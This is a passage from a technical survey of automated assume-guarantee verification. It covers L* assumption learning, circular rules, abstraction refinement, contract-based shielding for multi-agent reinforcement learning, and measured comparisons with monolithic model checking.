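Abd Elkader wrote his thesis under Orna Grumberg and Sharon Shoham, with help from Corina Păsăreanu, and describes its method as the first to automate circular assume-guarantee reasoning fully. It uses a circular rule for labelled transition systems. M ⊨ A ▷ P means that for every trace of M, if A allows the trace without its last action, then P allows the whole trace. To prove that M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P, one finds two assumptions, g₁ and g₂, such that:

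1. M₁ ⊨ g₂ ▷ g₁
2. M₂ ⊨ g₁ ▷ g₂
3. g₁ ∥ g₂ satisfies P

The first two premises are circular, but induction on trace length shows that the reasoning is sound. Together they establish that g₁ ∥ g₂ allows everything the composed system does, and P then follows from the third premise.

Abd Elkader illustrates the rule with a variant of the communication channel. Input can now perform a stray *ack* at the start, and Output can perform a stray second *send*. The property is that *send* and *ack* alternate, which neither component satisfies alone. The tool finds two assumptions with two states each: g₁ forbids a second *send* until an *ack* has occurred, and g₂ allows an *ack* only directly after a *send*. Together they force the two actions to alternate.

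A method built on the learning algorithm L* produces a three-state assumption for the basic rule. That assumption has to cover everything Output can do, including what it does after a *send* that Input takes no part in. The circular rule doesn't have to cover that behavior, because g₁ has already failed by then and Output is no longer bound by its obligation.

The two assumptions depend on each other, so the tool cannot construct them one after the other. It proposes a pair, checks the three premises, and uses any counterexample to improve the pair. Suppose premise 1 fails because M₁ can perform a trace σ followed by an action *a*, where g₂ allows σ but g₁ forbids the final *a*. If the sequence does not reveal a real violation of P, then either g₂ should forbid σ or g₁ should allow σ followed by *a*. It is not yet clear which, so the tool records this either-or condition as a constraint.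 A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for a new pair that satisfies all the constraints collected so far.

The search begins with the smallest assumptions and allows more states only when no smaller pair satisfies the constraints. It always terminates with either a real violation or a pair that has the fewest total states. The channel is too small to benefit, since two assumptions of two states each have four states in total. But in all of Abd Elkader's experiments, the two assumptions together were smaller than the single one from the L*-based method.

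### Contracts between learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn policies by trial and error in a shared environment. A shield removes unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses, during training and afterwards. If each agent has its own shield and the agents cannot communicate, the safety of one agent's action may depend on what another does at the same moment.

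*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, every combination except (1, 1) is safe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). If each shield permits an action only when it is safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent may ever choose 1, and the team loses (1, 0), its best safe combination. If the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first agent's shield can permit both actions, because the only possible combinations, (0, 0) and (1, 0), are safe.

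A contract in this method consists of one obligation per agent, each a safety property, which together must imply the safety requirement for the whole team. Each agent may rely on the obligations of all the others. To justify this, Adalat and colleagues certify all the obligations at once:

1. They translate each obligation into a small automaton that detects when it has been broken, and form all combinations of an environment state with one state from each automaton.
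2. They delete every combination in which some obligation has been broken.
3. They delete every combination from which the shields cannot keep the system inside the remaining set. To keep it there, each agent must have at least one permitted action, and every joint choice of permitted actions must lead only to combinations that remain.
4. They repeat the third step until there is nothing left to delete.

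The result is called a fixed point because another round would not change it. If the initial combination is still in the set, the contract is certified, and each agent's shield permits that agent's share of the actions found in step 3. Safety follows by induction on time, as it did for the delayed copying pair, because the system starts inside the set and no permitted choice leads out of it. The agents don't need to communicate while they act, as long as each can work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

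Although the method lets the agents act separately, certification still builds their joint state space. Each environment state already describes all the agents together, and the automata multiply the number of states further. Adalat and colleagues may replace the environment with a finite abstraction, but they rebuild the product for every candidate contract that implies the team's requirement.

The experiments cover six simulated tasks with two or three learning agents each. A search over short formulas proposed the candidate contracts:

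| Task | Learning agents | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon (keeping a safe distance) | 2 | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector (routing on a grid) | 2 | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains on a single track) | 2 | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging (joint loading) | 2 | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate (holding doors open) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 2 | 1,369 | 16 |

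During training, a selection algorithm tries certified contracts and favours those under which the team earns more. It changes contracts only between episodes, so safety does not depend on its choices. Adalat and colleagues ran each setting three times for a million steps. In Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, independent shields could not enforce the chosen requirement because they would have left some agent without a permitted action. In the other three tasks, contracts brought higher rewards than independent shields and approached the reward of a shielded central controller. Training took about as long as with independent shields, excluding the time needed to generate and certify the contracts.

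The closest earlier method, which Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling published in 2024, avoids circular contracts. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the agents have a fixed order, and each may rely only on the guarantees of agents before it. The agents also train one at a time in this order, so each trains alongside the behavior it will later encounter. The method works only if the dependencies do not form a cycle, and it does not specify how to find the local guarantees automatically.

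Ordering the agents would be enough for the two-action example, because the second agent can promise to choose 0 without relying on anyone, and the first can then rely on that promise. The certified contract that Adalat and colleagues describe for Pressure Plate seems to have the same structure. Two agents promise to stay on the plates that hold the doors open, and a third relies on them when it goes through the doors. These cases show that contracts between agents are useful, but not that the contracts have to be circular.

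## How can the assumptions be found automatically?

For about twenty years, people had to write the assumptions for assume-guarantee proofs by hand, and Cobleigh and colleagues attribute the method's limited practical impact to this manual work. An assumption must forbid every sequence of interface actions along which M₁ could violate the property P, but allow every sequence that M₂ can perform. Writing one requires understanding both components in detail. If a premise fails, the engineer still has to find out whether the system is wrong or only the assumption.

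An assumption A is suitable exactly when it allows everything that M₂ does at the interface and nothing that the weakest assumption, A_w, forbids. Suitable assumptions therefore range from M₂'s own interface behavior, the strictest, to A_w, the most permissive. If the system violates P, no suitable assumption exists. Several algorithms can search this range, and they differ mainly in which end they approach.

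### Learning an assumption by trial and error

Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search in 2003 with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 and Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later improved. L* learns an unknown set of strings, provided that some finite automaton accepts exactly that set. It relies on answers to two types of question. A membership query is about whether a particular string belongs to the set. A conjecture is a complete automaton, and the answer must either confirm it or supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

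Here, the strings are sequences of interface actions, the unknown set contains the sequences that A_w allows, and a model checker supplies the answers. For a membership query, the tool turns the sequence into a small transition system that performs these actions in order and then stops. The sequence belongs to the set exactly when M₁ satisfies P with this system as its assumption. Each membership query therefore involves only M₁ and one trace, not M₂.

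A conjecture serves as a candidate assumption A, which the tool tests in up to three steps:

1. It checks premise 1, ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. If this fails, A is too weak, because it allows a sequence that leads M₁ to a violation. L* receives the sequence and builds a new conjecture.
2. If premise 1 holds, the tool checks premise 2, ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩. If this also holds, the system satisfies P and the search is over.
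3. If premise 2 fails, M₂ can perform a sequence that A forbids. The tool runs this sequence against M₁, as it would for a membership query. If M₁ violates P, the two runs combine into a run of the whole system that breaks P, and the tool reports it. If M₁ does not violate P, then A is too strong, and L* receives the sequence and builds a new conjecture.

Cobleigh and colleagues tried this on two components of the K9 rover's control software, a main component and one that monitors conditions. The property was that once the main component has read a certain shared variable, the monitor does not read it until the main component has cleared it. L* conjectured assumptions with one, two, three and five states. The first three failed premise 1. The five-state assumption satisfied premise 1, but the main component could perform a sequence of actions that the assumption forbade. When the tool ran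 that sequence against the monitor, the monitor violated the property, so the property was false.

Given enough memory, the loop always ends with a correct answer. Each counterexample shows a difference between the conjecture and A_w, so if nothing stops the loop earlier, L* eventually conjectures A_w. Premise 1 then holds by definition, and any failure of premise 2 is a real violation. If the computer runs out of memory first, the latest conjecture is still an approximate description of what M₁ needs from its environment. Cobleigh and colleagues also point out that L* can learn A_w before anyone has chosen M₂. The checks on M₂ are then replaced by a conformance test, which generates sequences designed to expose any error in the conjecture.

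An engineer, a random search or a language model could propose the assumption instead of L* without affecting soundness, because the two premises decide whether a candidate works. A bad candidate would waste a check but could not produce a false proof. The same holds for an invariant, a condition meant to be true in every reachable state, because a checker can test whether it is true initially and whether every step preserves it. L* does guarantee that the search ends, which a language model cannot do because its next proposal need not be any closer to a suitable assumption. The premises test only the assumption, so if a language model also wrote the property or the models of the components, a mistake there could pass both checks.

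### The run on the communication channel

For the channel, M₁ is Input, M₂ is Output, P is Order, and the interface alphabet consists of *send*, *output* and *ack*. L* begins with queries about very short sequences. A_w allows *send* and *ack* as first actions but forbids *output*.

L* treats two sequences as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that distinguishes them. It has not yet found one that distinguishes the state after *send* from the initial state, so its first conjecture is the one-state assumption that always allows *send* and *ack* but never *output*. As before, this assumption fails premise 1 because of the run *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*.

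L* receives only the interface actions of this run, *send* and *ack*. An *ack* is harmless at the start but harmful after *send*, so the two situations need different states. L* adds *ack* to its table as a continuation to test after every sequence:

| Sequence | On its own | Followed by *ack* |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | allowed | allowed |
| *ack* | allowed | allowed |
| *send* | allowed | forbidden |
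| *send*, *output* | allowed | allowed |
| *send*, *send* | allowed | allowed |
| *output* | forbidden | forbidden |
| *send*, *ack* | forbidden | forbidden |

The full table also has rows for *output* followed by each of the three actions. The tool can mark them all as forbidden without running anything, because no later action can undo a violation of a safety property.

The rows show three patterns, and each becomes a state. Sequences with "allowed" in both columns lead to state 0, *send* leads to state 1, and sequences with "forbidden" in both columns lead to the error state. Input cannot take part in a second *send*, so the row for *send*, *send* matches the row for the empty sequence, and the second *send* leads back to state 0. The resulting assumption is the two-state A from the proof by hand. Both premises hold for A, so the loop stops after two conjectures, without reaching the four-state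 weakest assumption.

The second conjecture is larger than the first, which had only one state. It now allows *output* after *send* but no longer allows *ack* after *send*, so it is neither strictly more permissive nor strictly more restrictive. Păsăreanu and colleagues stress that only the size of the conjectures is certain to grow.

If we replace Output with Output′, the variant that accepts several *send* actions in a row, the run is the same until premise 2, which fails with the sequence *send*, *send*, *output*. The test against Input finds no violation, so A is too strong. L* then conjectures an assumption with three states and finally the weakest assumption, for which both premises hold.

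### How many queries it takes

If the automaton to be learned has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures, because each conjecture has more states than the one before and every wrong one has fewer than n. It makes O(kn² + n log m) membership queries, where k is the number of actions in the alphabet and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

The kn² term comes from the table, which has at most n rows for the states, up to kn more for the sequences one action longer, and at most n columns. The n log m term comes from the counterexamples. L* has to find where the conjecture goes wrong in each one, and a binary search does this in about log m queries. For the channel's weakest assumption, k is 3 and n is 5 (four states plus the error state), so L* could make at most four wrong conjectures, and it made three in the run with Output′.

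These bounds are polynomial in n, but n can be exponential in the number of states of M₁, because L* produces only deterministic automata, in which a sequence of actions never leads to two different states. The bounds also leave out the computation each check requires. Each conjecture that passes premise 1 requires a search of M₂ combined with A, and M₂ may be most of the system.

For systems with more than two components, Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the learning loop recursively, with a new instance of L* for each assumption in the chain. Even a candidate that L* later discards can therefore trigger a series of learning runs further down the chain. With the symmetric rule, each component has its own instance of L*, and only the last premise combines the assumptions they learn. If that premise fails, the tool checks the counterexample against every component. The violation is real if all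 of them can take part in it. Otherwise, the tool weakens the assumption of each component that cannot.

### Leaving actions out of the assumption

The number of queries grows with the size of the alphabet, and the assumption often grows too. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate this with two clients that share a resource. Each client requests the resource, waits for a server to grant or deny the request, uses the resource and then cancels the reservation. The property is that the clients never hold the resource at the same time. With the two clients as M₁ and the server as M₂, the interface has eight actions (*request*, *grant*, *deny* and *cancel* for each client), and L* learns an assumption with eight states.

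The property mentions only the four *grant* and *cancel* actions. When L* uses just these four, the assumption has three states, enough to record whether the resource is free, held by client 1 or held by client 2. Requests and denials don't affect the property, but an assumption over all eight actions still has to track them.

A proof over a reduced alphabet is as good as any other, because the two premises still imply the conclusion. A violation, however, may be spurious. Suppose the alphabet contains both *grant* actions and client 1's *cancel*, but not client 2's. The server can perform this harmless sequence:

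- client 2 requests the resource, receives it and cancels
- client 1 requests the resource and receives it

Only the two *grant* actions are in the reduced alphabet, so the tool tests the clients against the sequence "client 2 receives the resource, then client 1 receives it". This sequence doesn't force client 2 to cancel in between, so both clients can hold the resource at the same time, and the tool finds a violation that the real system would never produce.

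To detect such cases, the tool repeats the test with the server's sequence over the full interface alphabet. If the clients still violate the property, the error is real. If not, the tool compares the server's sequence with the clients' violating run to find actions that the alphabet lacks. Here only client 2's *cancel* occurs in one and not the other, so the tool adds it and restarts L*. Each round adds at least one action, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of interface actions. In the worst case, the tool ends up with the full alphabet. Păsăreanu and colleagues start from the interface actions that the property mentions, which are already sufficient in this example.

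How much alphabet refinement helps depends on the system. In a model of the Mars Exploration Rover software with three users, L* with the full alphabet had reached an assumption of 377 states when it hit the experiment's resource limits. With refinement, eight states were enough. In a model of a graphical user interface called Chiron, with four of the modules that draw on the screen, refinement barely reduced the largest assumption for one property, from 39 states to 38.

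A smaller alphabet also makes the weakest assumption stricter. If two sequences differ only in actions outside the alphabet, the assumption cannot distinguish them, so it must forbid both if either is dangerous. M₂ may then fail premise 2 because of a safe sequence.

### Starting from M₂ instead of M₁

L* approaches the permissive end of the range because its target is A_w. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement* (Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou) starts from M₂ instead and builds the assumption by merging its states. The merged system can do everything M₂ can do at the interface, and usually more, so premise 2 holds by construction and the tool checks only premise 1. If that check fails, the tool replays the counterexample on M₂. If M₂ can perform it, the violation is real. Otherwise the merging introduced the violation, and the tool splits one of the merged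 states to remove it.

Their example is the channel with an output component that, like Output′, accepts repeated *send* actions. The first abstraction merges its three states into one, which allows every action at any time. Premise 1 fails because *output* can come first. The actual component cannot begin with *output*, so the tool separates the one state in which *output* is possible from the other two. The refined assumption has two states:

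- In state 0, *ack* leaves the assumption where it is and *send* leads to state 1.
- In state 1, *send* leaves it where it is and *output* leads back to state 0.

Premise 1 now holds. The method needed two attempts and two states, while L* needed four attempts and four states.

L* missed this assumption because it conflicts with the table in the L* run. The refined assumption forbids the sequence *send*, *send*, *ack*, while A_w allows it because the sequence cannot occur in the system. Allowing or forbidding such a sequence makes no difference to the proof, but membership queries are answered according to what A_w allows, and every conjecture has to agree with every entry in the table.

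Another advantage of abstraction refinement is that its assumptions may be nondeterministic, and a nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially smaller than the smallest deterministic one for the same sequences. In the worst case, the method keeps splitting states until it has rebuilt M₂, which takes at most as many refinements as M₂ has states, so its results depend on the size of M₂. Bobaru and colleagues divided one version of the Chiron model into parts of 906 and 924 states, and the largest assumption had 41 states with abstraction refinement and 140 with L*. In another version, M₂ had 5,559 states, almost seven times as many as M₁ combined with its property, and abstraction refinement needed 160 states, compared with 39 for L*. When Bobaru and colleagues divided the systems as evenly as possible, abstraction refinement produced the smaller assumption in 16 of 21 comparisons.

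### The smallest assumption

Neither method looks for the smallest assumption in the range, which is called a minimal separating automaton. It must accept every sequence that M₂ can perform and reject every sequence that A_w forbids, but it may treat all other sequences in whatever way saves states. For Output′, the two-state assumption from abstraction refinement is minimal. Output′ performs all three interface actions, so a one-state assumption would have to allow all of them at any time, including an *output* at the start.

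A SAT solver can find a minimal separating automaton from samples. The tool keeps a list of sequences that the assumption must allow and a list of those it must forbid. The solver finds the smallest automaton that agrees with both lists, and the tool checks the two premises with that automaton as the assumption. If premise 1 fails, the tool adds a sequence to forbid, and if premise 2 fails, it adds one to allow. A sequence that belongs on both lists is a real violation. The first automaton to satisfy both premises is as small as possible, because the samples have already ruled out every smaller one. Abd Elkader's search for pairs of circular assumptions works in a similar way.

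The drawback is the solver's running time. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding a smallest deterministic automaton consistent with given samples is NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. L* finds its automaton faster because its queries settle every entry in its table. It can then read off the smallest automaton that fits the table, but that automaton may be much larger than the proof requires. Whether a minimal assumption is worth the extra search depends on how much computation the premises take to check, since a small assumption makes every later check easier.

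### Large alphabets and unbounded data

When components share variables instead of discrete actions, each combination of values is one letter of the alphabet. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 letters, and the L* table needs a row for every letter in every state. One remedy is a symbolic version of L*, which represents the letters by binary decision diagrams but still lists the assumption's states one by one.

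*Symbolic Assume-Guarantee Reasoning through BDD Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2014) represents the whole assumption by formulas. One formula describes the assumption's possible starting states, and another describes which pairs of states form a step. A separate learning algorithm infers the decision diagram of each formula. In the notation of the two-component rule, a membership query is now the question of whether M₂ can start in a given state or take a given step. The learners' target is therefore M₂ itself, but they stop as soon as a simpler assumption satisfies both premises.

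Learning a diagram of size n over m yes-or-no variables takes at most n conjectures and 2n(⌈log₂ m⌉ + 3n) membership queries. With twenty variables, a step involves forty values, twenty before it and twenty after. If the diagram has size 100, the bound is about 61,000 queries, whereas a complete table of possible steps would have 2⁴⁰ entries, more than a trillion. Keeping the number of queries this low depends on the diagram staying small, which no bound guarantees.

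The symbolic approach also produces too many counterexamples. A symbolic model checker returns sets of states, which may contain an enormous number of faulty runs, but a learner can use only one counterexample at a time. A procedure by He and colleagues keeps all of them. After each new conjecture, it looks for known spurious runs that the conjecture still allows and passes one to the learner. It repeats the computationally intensive check of premise 1 only when none are left.

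For programs with unbounded data, L* may have no finite automaton to learn. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* proves that this can happen with the weakest assumption for programs that exchange values over channels. Its method uses program statements as the letters of the alphabet and checks separately whether a sequence of statements can run. For instance, no run can set x to 3 and then pass the test x ≥ 4. The method always terminates if the program satisfies the property, but it may run forever if the program does not.

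When this method finds a real violation, it tries to repair M₂ and continues the proof with the repaired program. In one example, M₂ reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to M₁, which encrypts it by doubling it. The property forbids overflow, but doubling a password of 2⁶³ gives 2⁶⁴, which overflows. The tool infers that the password must be less than 2⁶³ and adds this condition to M₂. The next round proves the property for the repaired program.

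### Deriving assumptions from specifications

Early in a design, there may be no M₂ to model, and the engineer may have only temporal specifications from which an algorithm must construct the components. Dewes and Dimitrova study this problem in *Compositional High-Quality Synthesis* for requirements that a system can satisfy to a degree between 0 and 1. Each component has its own requirements, all components share a safety requirement, and the system must achieve the highest satisfaction value that its inputs permit.

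In Dewes and Dimitrova's example, component 1 controls the signal o₁ and component 2 controls o₂. Component 2 has to make o₂ true infinitely often, but the shared requirement forces o₂ to be false one step after o₁ is true. If component 1 kept o₁ true forever, component 2 could never succeed. Component 2 must therefore assume that o₁ is false infinitely often, and component 1 must assume that component 2 respects the shared requirement. Component 1 can satisfy component 2's assumption without lowering its own score. Dewes and Dimitrova refine such assumptions and guarantees step by step, following earlier work on negotiating them between components. An algorithm can then construct each component separately.

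*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) calculates new contracts from existing ones. The composition operation produces the contract of two connected components. The quotient operation produces the contract that a missing component must satisfy for the system to meet a given target, which plays a role similar to the weakest assumption. The contracts are written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic with conditions that hold at the start, at every step, or infinitely often.

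The hard part is removing the internal variables. A contract for the whole system should mention only what is visible from outside, but the proof needs information carried by the internal variables. For an assumption, the algorithm computes a condition on the external variables that is sufficient for all internal values the contracts allow. For a guarantee, it keeps what still follows when the internal values are unknown. The exact result may not be expressible in GR(1). For example, a requirement might say that every signal p that is true infinitely often is also true together with s infinitely often. This holds only if s eventually becomes true forever, which GR(1) cannot express. Narter and colleagues accept an approximation in such cases. The assumption may be stricter than necessary and the guarantee weaker than possible, but the contract remains sound.

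They apply the method to an emergency braking system. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and sends speed commands to the vehicle. At distances between 15 and 20 metres, it may command a speed as low as a tenth of the distance per second, such as 1.8 metres per second at 18 metres. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 metres per second. The conflict isn't visible in either contract alone, but composing them produces a new assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever there is no warning.

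The system gives no warning beyond 15 metres, so the new assumption means that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away. A car approaching a stationary obstacle from farther away would violate this, because at the speeds in the model it cannot cross that range in a single one-second step. An engineer who read the computed assumption would have good reason to change one of the contracts, for instance by raising the supervisor's lowest command.

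For the quotient, Narter and colleagues kept the vehicle and computed what any supervisor would have to do. The target limits the vehicle's next speed so that at least one metre of clearance remains after a second's travel. The vehicle may exceed its commanded speed by half a metre per second, so the computed contract limits the commanded speed, in metres per second, to the distance in metres minus 1.5. The contract also requires a commanded speed of at least 2 metres per second infinitely often when there is no warning, which rules out a supervisor that never lets the car move. Computing both the system's contract and the missing supervisor's took a median of 0.93 seconds.

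This example is small, and the running time rises steeply with the number of variables to remove. In one family of test problems with yes-or-no variables, finding a sufficient condition took 0.06 seconds for two variables and 27 seconds for six, and with eight it exceeded the 600-second limit. Adding "infinitely often" conditions increases the time much less. With six of them, the approximate method took less than half a second, while an exact method based on automata exceeded 300 seconds.

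Narter and colleagues also compared their results with exact answers on thousands of small random problems. They found no unsound results, but among the problems with a nontrivial answer, only 35.3% of the sufficient conditions were exact, compared with 78.6% of the consequences. An assumption computed this way may therefore reject an acceptable component, as the two-state assumption for the channel rejects Output′.

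## How much has the method saved in measured comparisons?

Once a computer could find the assumptions, researchers could time the whole method, including the search, and compare it with monolithic verification of the same system. The results range from more than a thousand times faster to more than a thousand times slower. Much of the difference depends on where they divided the system and how large an assumption the division required.

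### Learning compared with a monolithic search

Păsăreanu and colleagues compared L* with the ordinary monolithic search of the same model checker, LTSA. They used three models that grow when one adds copies of a component:

- Gas Station has two pumps, an operator and three to five customers. The operator must give each customer the right change for the pump they used.
- Chiron, the graphical user interface, has two to five "artists", the modules that draw on the screen. Property 1 requires the dispatcher to notify the artists of an event before it receives the next one, and property 2 forbids it to notify them of an event it has not received.
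- The Mars Exploration Rover model has two to six users, and the rover must never communicate and drive at the same time.

Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory. These are the results for the asymmetric rule, applied recursively, with alphabet refinement:

| Model | Copies | Learning (seconds) | Monolithic (seconds) | Learning (MB) | Monolithic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Station | 3 | 13.29 | 0.034 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
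| Gas Station | 4 | 22.50 | 0.13 | 3.42 | 2.29 |
| Gas Station | 5 | 46.90 | 0.78 | 5.34 | 6.33 |
| Chiron, property 1 | 2 | 2.38 | 0.041 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Chiron, property 1 | 3 | 2.77 | 0.062 | 1.18 | 1.53 |
| Chiron, property 1 | 4 | 3.53 | 0.147 | 2.13 | 2.75 |
| Chiron, property 1 | 5 | 6.56 | 1.202 | 7.82 | 13.39 |
| Chiron, property 2 | 2 | 40.11 | 0.035 | 1.68 | 1.21 |
| Chiron, property 2 | 3 | unfinished | 0.072 | at least 28.00 | 1.63 |
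| Chiron, property 2 | 4 | unfinished | 0.173 | at least 23.81 | 2.89 |
| Chiron, property 2 | 5 | unfinished | 1.53 | at least 32.03 | 15.70 |
| Rover | 2 | 1.60 | 0.024 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| Rover | 3 | 4.76 | 0.111 | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Rover | 4 | 13.68 | 1.46 | 9.61 | 14.29 |
| Rover | 5 | 35.23 | 27.73 | 19.03 | 14.24 |
| Rover | 6 | 91.82 | unfinished after 600 | 47.09 | over 1 GB |

Learning was faster than monolithic search in one of the 16 cases and used less memory in seven. With six rover users, learning finished in about 92 seconds and used 47 MB, while monolithic search ran out of memory. On Chiron's second property with five artists, learning was still running after 30 minutes, while monolithic search took a second and a half.

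These counts are a poor guide to larger systems, because the two methods' running times grow at different rates. In the rover model, going from four users to five made the monolithic search 19 times slower, and each earlier step had also slowed it more than the one before. Learning took between 2.6 and 3 times as long with each additional user. That is still exponential growth over the range tested, even though the largest assumption gained only two states per user, from six with two users to 14 with six users.

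The choice of tests worked against learning, because Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately picked Gas Station and Chiron properties on which it had done badly in earlier experiments. But they also chose a favourable order for the components offline, by comparing the interface sizes that different orders would produce. For some larger systems there were too many orders to compare, so they reused the order that had suited a smaller version.

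Alphabet refinement improved learning's own performance much more than it changed how learning compared with the monolithic search. Learning finished 13 of the 16 cases with refinement but only one, the rover with two users, without it.

### Trying every division into two parts

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, examined whether assume-guarantee reasoning can verify larger systems than monolithic verification can. For a set of systems and properties, they considered every way of dividing each system into two parts. A system of ten modules has 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 ways to choose which modules belong to M₁ and which to M₂. They then enlarged the systems by repeating some of the tasks and tracked the divisions as the systems grew. So that the outcome would not depend on one tool, they used two verifiers, LTSA and FLAVERS, the second of which checks concurrent programs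 by analysing the flow of events through them.

Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a property on a larger system than monolithic verification could in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke described the results as discouraging. They had already written in the 2006 conference version that their results, though preliminary, raised doubts about the usefulness of the method.

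Being able to verify systems a few sizes larger can be a substantial gain. If each additional rover user made the monolithic search 19 times slower, a method that could handle two more users would help as much as a computer about 360 times as fast. But it would not be enough for someone who needed to add a third.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, summarise part of the same study more favourably. They report that for most of the four Gas Station and nine Chiron properties in the study, learning did better than monolithic verification and produced assumptions with a single state. The two accounts are compatible if learning often used fewer resources on systems that both methods could handle, but could seldom handle sizes that monolithic verification could not.

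The study used L* without alphabet refinement, so its results could understate what the method can save. The 16 cases above test refinement on some of the study's harder properties. Refinement helped learning in most of them, but the rover with six users remained the only case that learning could finish and the monolithic search could not. The easier properties might have given a better result.

A better division of the modules into two groups is unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the study considered every such division. Using more than two parts, or splitting individual modules, might still have changed it.

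### Where to divide a system

Measurements by Păsăreanu and colleagues show how much the number of parts can matter. For the rover with four users, they also tried dividing the system into two halves, one with two users and the other with the remaining two users and the arbiter. The assumption had ten states, as many as the largest one in the recursive proof, but learning took 1,194 seconds and 514 MB, compared with 14 seconds and 10 MB when it handled one component at a time. A small assumption cannot help much when the component on either side of it is itself a large composition.

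For Chiron's second property, dividing the system into two parts worked better than the recursive method. With five artists, the recursive method did not finish, but learning took 18 seconds and produced a three-state assumption when the event dispatchers were on one side and everything else was on the other. The symmetric rule also proved this property, in 58 seconds. On the rover with five users, the symmetric rule was faster than monolithic search, taking 22.7 seconds instead of 27.7. But even with the best rule and division chosen in advance for every case, learning would have been faster than monolithic search in only two of the 16 cases.

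In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur ignored the module boundaries. They treated a system as a set of yes-or-no variables, each with a rule for its next value. They then used a program to divide the variables among components of roughly equal size, aiming for few variables that affect the next value of a variable in another component. Finding the best division is NP-complete, so they used a fast approximate algorithm that engineers also use to lay out circuits.

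Nam and Alur compared their tool with NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, on 14 examples with a two-hour limit. Most of the examples came from NuSMV's collection, and they had enlarged these because the originals were too easy. One family of examples was artificial, and they knew beforehand that it had small assumptions.

Nam and Alur's compositional tool did better than NuSMV in ten of the 14 examples. In four of these, NuSMV did not finish within two hours, while their tool needed between 0.7 and 32 seconds. In another, their tool reduced the time from 3,324 seconds to 1.8. NuSMV did better in the other four examples. It solved two versions of a bus arbiter in 0.1 seconds each, while the compositional tool took more than 330 seconds. It also solved two versions of a model called "barrel" on which the compositional tool ran out of time. Nam and Alur blame large assumptions for these results.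 The arbiter's assumptions had more than 100 states each, and all 21 of its variables were part of the interface.

The tally leaves out two other versions of an example called "guidance". The new tool did not finish either in two hours, although Nam and Alur's previous tool had solved them in about two and six minutes. The previous tool used a different proof rule and a division that Nam and Alur had chosen by hand.

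They also tested whether more components are better. The table gives the time in seconds for four of the examples:

| Example | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple4 | 1,526 | 1.8 | 0.7 | over 7,200 |
| guidance2 | 1,680 | 34 | 6.6 | over 7,200 |
| robot1 | 283 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | 654 |
| syncarb4 (the arbiter) | 332 | 643 | 4,520 | 0.1 |

Nam and Alur conclude that users have to experiment with the number of parts. This weakens the comparison with NuSMV, because the times they report, 0.7 and 6.6 seconds, cover only the most successful of the three attempts.

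The number of shared variables and the size of the largest part are misleading guides for choosing a division before trying it. When simple4 was divided into two parts, they shared five variables, and the larger part had 49 variables including its interface. When it was divided into four, the parts shared 37 variables, and the largest had 53. The division into two took 2,000 times as long, although it was lower on both measures. The assumptions had two states each in every case.

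The method of searching for assumptions can affect verification time as much as the way the system is divided. Nam and Alur added a shortcut in which the tool, before L* enlarges a failed conjecture, removes the transitions responsible for the failure and tests whether the remaining assumption is good enough. On an example called "msi1", using the same division into two parts, the tool did not finish within two hours without the shortcut but found assumptions of two states each in 0.3 seconds with it.

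Zhu, He and colleagues, in *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, tried to improve the division by keeping together variables that often occur in the same update rules. They compared their divisions with Nam and Alur's method of dividing and with a monolithic check. Both kinds of division beat the monolithic check on seven of eight models, but each failed on a different one:

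| Model | Zhu and colleagues' division (seconds) | Nam and Alur's method (seconds) | Monolithic (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| syncarb10 | 76.13 | 129.2 | over 1,200 |
| peterson | 0.65 | 113.8 | 27.67 |
| guidance | 19.93 | 4.11 | 18.75 |

The peterson model has only nine variables, and seven of them were in the interface in both divisions, yet one division was 175 times faster than the other. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their method did badly on the guidance model because most of its variables interact directly with at most two others, which leaves few patterns to find. They also chose some settings separately for each model.

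All these speed-ups depend on the monolithic tool used for comparison. A model named "msi3" appears in both papers. NuSMV had not finished checking it after two hours on Nam and Alur's 750 MHz workstation, but Zhu and colleagues' monolithic check took 10 seconds on a 3 GHz computer. If the two models are the same, the newer check was at least 700 times faster, far more than the faster processor explains. In that case, the advantage of dividing the model shrinks from more than 200-fold in the older comparison to less than fourfold in the newer one.

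In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) treat the choice of components as the main problem, because checking a system's existing components may take longer than checking the whole system. Their tool, Recomp-Verify, splits a specification into small pieces and combines some of them into larger components before verifying anything. Four pieces can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, so the tool uses rules of thumb to select a few groupings and runs them in parallel.

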